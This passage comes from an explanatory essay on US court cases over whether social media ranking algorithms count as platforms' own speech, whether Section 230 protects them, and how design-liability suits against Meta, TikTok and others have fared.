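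The judges contrasted this with an earlier case about a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed and allegedly encouraged them to drive too fast, a danger that didn't depend on anyone else's post. The women had also complained that people could post in Burmese but couldn't report posts in it. An earlier ruling might have helped them here, but they didn't pursue the argument properly on appeal.

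Judge Marsha Berzon agreed that precedent required this result but urged a larger panel of the court to change it. In her view, publishing includes deciding whether to carry, alter or withdraw a post, but not recommending it, which she compared to the work of a marketer or matchmaker. She agreed with *Anderson* that recommendations are a platform's own speech. For her, it doesn't matter whether a personalised algorithm, a cruder one or a person produces them. Judge William Fletcher joined her opinion, so two of the three judges would have rejected Meta's Section 230 defence had precedent allowed it.

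Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the main opinion, added a narrower concurrence. He also thought the court had stretched "publisher" too far, but he considered a case about a 2009 algorithm the wrong one for correcting this. He would prefer a case about a modern personalised feed, or about a company that boosts posts because of its own values. If Platformer was right that Twitter multiplied the scores of Elon Musk's posts, that might have provided such a case. Nelson also doubted that Facebook is a "product" under California law, so the women might have lost even without Section 230.

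Neither concurrence changed the outcome or binds later judges. The women asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

The Fourth Circuit has also sided with Meta, in a case alleging that Facebook's recommendations radicalised a mass shooter. Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?* quotes the judges as saying that Facebook "has chosen to automate much of its editorial decision-making". The judges gave the automated decisions the same protection as an editor's.

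### Feeds without a message

Several state judges have described TikTok's feed in almost the opposite way. Fourteen attorneys general sued the company in October 2024, alleging that it harmed young users and misled the public. TikTok replied that its recommendations were protected speech, but by Zhao's count, at least ten of the attorneys general have defeated its attempts to end their cases early.

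The Illinois complaint alleged that the algorithm uses only people's interactions with videos, not the videos' subject matter, and is meant only to keep people engaged. The judge let the case proceed because *Moody* had not ruled on that kind of feed. In New York, a judge said the complaint concerned the user's editorial choices and not necessarily TikTok's. A North Carolina judge thought a reasonable person could see the feed as a reflection of the user's tastes. All three ruled at an early stage, when judges assume the facts in the complaint are true. TikTok can still try to show that its algorithm works differently.

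Zhao supports these rulings and proposes looking at the data a ranker uses and the goal engineers train it for. He argues that if neither involves the content of the videos, the company isn't expressing a preference about them.

Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar, objects that people chose engagement as the goal, for human purposes. Zhao answers that if wanting to show relevant posts were enough, even a chronological feed could count as speech. Douek and fellow legal scholar Genevieve Lakier doubt that many feeds are free of content standards, since every platform moderates. Zhao replies that moderation and ranking are separate systems, but users see the result of both in one feed. X's software, for example, scores posts based on users' past behaviour and then removes violent ones.

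Ranking weights make the distinction harder to draw. An engineer who gives replies more weight needn't have any opinion about the mayor in the previous section's example, but she can predict that posts that start arguments will rank above posts about puppies. Her choice may not express a message, but the company can still be responsible for its consequences, just as a carmaker is responsible for its choice of brakes, which isn't speech.

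Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, took a similar view of feeds on 5 August 2026, when he refused to block a state law restricting personalised feeds for children. Meta, TikTok and Google had argued that the law interfered with their editorial choices. According to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*, Davila compared the feeds to a mirror that shows users their own perceived interests.

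### Juries and product design

If a feed can be a company's act without being its speech, lawyers can challenge it much as they would a dangerous product. They argue that autoplay, infinite scroll or notifications cause harm whatever any particular post contains.

In the first trial of an individual's claim, a young woman said her addiction to social media had led to depression and anxiety. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent. The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials* puts the damages at $4.2 million for Meta and $1.8 million for Google, which owns YouTube. In June the judge refused a new trial, reasoning that the verdict concerned design features, not content. Both companies have appealed.

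The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for $375 million in a case about the sexual exploitation of children. Zhao writes that the jury found Instagram had recommended potential abusers' accounts to minors. Later orders brought the total to more than $940 million. Meta says it will appeal. A separate $25 billion penalty in New Mexico in October concerned misleading statements about data privacy, not the design of feeds.

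Thousands of similar lawsuits are still pending, and the settlements reached so far leave the legal question open. In August Meta agreed to pay nearly all the states up to $18 billion over ten years and to limit how teenagers use its apps. *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that at the end of October the company settled with the last of two teenagers in the second Los Angeles trial, leaving Snap as the only defendant expected to face the jury. Companies have also had successes, including in November, when a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' claims, according to *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* (Curley, 2026).

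### The Buffalo shooting

Even if neither doctrine protects a company, a victim still has to show that the company's design caused her injury. In 2022 a white supremacist killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and relatives sued several companies, saying the companies' addictive platforms had helped to radicalise him. On 23 November 2026 New York's highest court dismissed the claims by four votes to three.

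The majority thought the complaints hadn't shown any addictive features for Amazon, Twitch, Discord and 4chan. For Meta, Google and Reddit, it held that the companies couldn't reasonably have foreseen that their designs would lead to the shooting. Goldman (2026) explains in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* that this let the majority dismiss those claims without deciding whether Section 230 applied.

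Judge Caitlin Halligan cast the deciding vote. She had little doubt that young users could connect harm to their own mental health with a platform's design, but thought the shooter's long planning made this case different. WXXI News' *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* (2026) quotes John Elmore, a lawyer for several families, as saying that the shooter could therefore sue if he proved that his addiction had harmed him, but the families of the people he killed could not.

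His complaint has force, but the distinction isn't arbitrary. Millions of people used the same feeds without killing anyone, whereas the plaintiffs say the features were built to produce compulsive use. The Rohingya case might have raised a harder question of foreseeability, because it concerned violence by many people over several years.

### The Supreme Court's part

The Supreme Court has not settled whether Section 230 covers ranking. In May 2026 it declined to hear Meta's appeal in a case brought by Vermont (Field, 2026, *High Court Won't Hear Meta Appeal In Vt. AG Suit*). Meta's petition argued that Vermont's courts had no jurisdiction over it, so the refusal has no bearing on Section 230.

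In August, Meta (2026) put the main issue to the Court, asking in a case from Nevada whether each of the two doctrines protects editorial decisions about how to publish other people's content. It also sought review of a unanimous Massachusetts ruling of 10 April that let the state sue over Instagram's design, according to MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026). However, The Standard names only New Mexico and Florida as staying out of the August settlement. If Nevada and Massachusetts joined it, the Court may have no dispute left to decide.

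In *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*, Goldman (2026) accuses the Massachusetts judges of analysing the word "publisher" in the statute at length while ignoring another relevant word, "speaker".

### Can a company have both protections?

In these cases, the more a company treats the machine's choices as its own, the stronger its claim that they are speech, but the weaker its claim that it is only carrying other people's content.

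In *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* (2026), Clay Calvert rejects this dilemma. He argues that selecting other people's posts may be a company's own expression without making the company the author of each post. In his view, constitutional rights and statutory protection are separate matters, and platforms use algorithms to apply human judgements on a huge scale. Corbin Barthold's think tank TechFreedom (2026) took the same side in the Buffalo case, warning that gutting Section 230 would be a catastrophic mistake.

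| View of a ranked feed | Is it the company's speech? | Does Section 230 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Calvert | Yes | Yes, for harm from users' posts |
| Third Circuit in *Anderson* | Yes | No |
| Ninth Circuit in *Doe* | Not for Section 230; free speech not decided | Yes |
| Nevada Supreme Court in Meta's case | No, for the features at issue | No |

The history of Section 230 supports Calvert. Prodigy lost in 1995 partly because it exercised editorial control, and Congress passed Section 230 to protect services that did so. It would be odd if a platform now lost that protection by exercising editorial judgement. A newspaper's choice of which letters to print is its own protected speech, but it is also a reason to hold the newspaper liable for what they contain. Section 230 removes that liability online without making the choice any less expressive. Even Judge Nelson accepts that whether a feed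 is speech under the First Amendment is a separate question from whether it is the platform's own content under Section 230.

Calvert's reply is weaker when the ranking itself contributes to the harm. Nylah Anderson would probably have lived if TikTok had recommended cooking videos instead. She might also have lived if the dangerous videos had stayed in TikTok's library without being recommended to her. The video and the recommendation were both necessary, so the cause of her death doesn't tell us whether to treat the claim as one about someone else's content. Congress could settle this by stating whether recommending a post counts as publishing it.

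The reply also doesn't defeat every claim about design. According to Meta (2026), Nevada's highest court rejected both defences and treated the features at issue as neutral design choices unconnected with the content or curation of posts. A company can fairly object that the harm still depends on content, because nobody would scroll for hours through posts that bored them. But the design can be judged separately, just as we can ask whether a casino's exits are hard to find even though its games also have to interest people.

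Calvert's critics may gain less than they expect by establishing that a recommendation is TikTok's own speech, because the First Amendment may then protect TikTok from having to pay for the consequences. In 1987 a federal appeals court threw out a jury's award against *Hustler* over the death of a 14-year-old who had tried a dangerous practice described in the magazine. TikTok could rely on that decision, although a court might distinguish printing an article for adults from choosing a video for a particular child.

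A company can therefore claim both protections without contradicting itself, but it must show both that human judgement shaped the feed and that the alleged harm came from what a user posted. Lawyers for a victim will search the company's free-speech cases for statements about how carefully its staff decide what to promote, while a state defending a new law will quote the company's claims that the feed only follows users' behaviour. This may discourage companies from recording why they chose a particular weight or threshold, but investigators need such records to trace an outcome to the people responsible.
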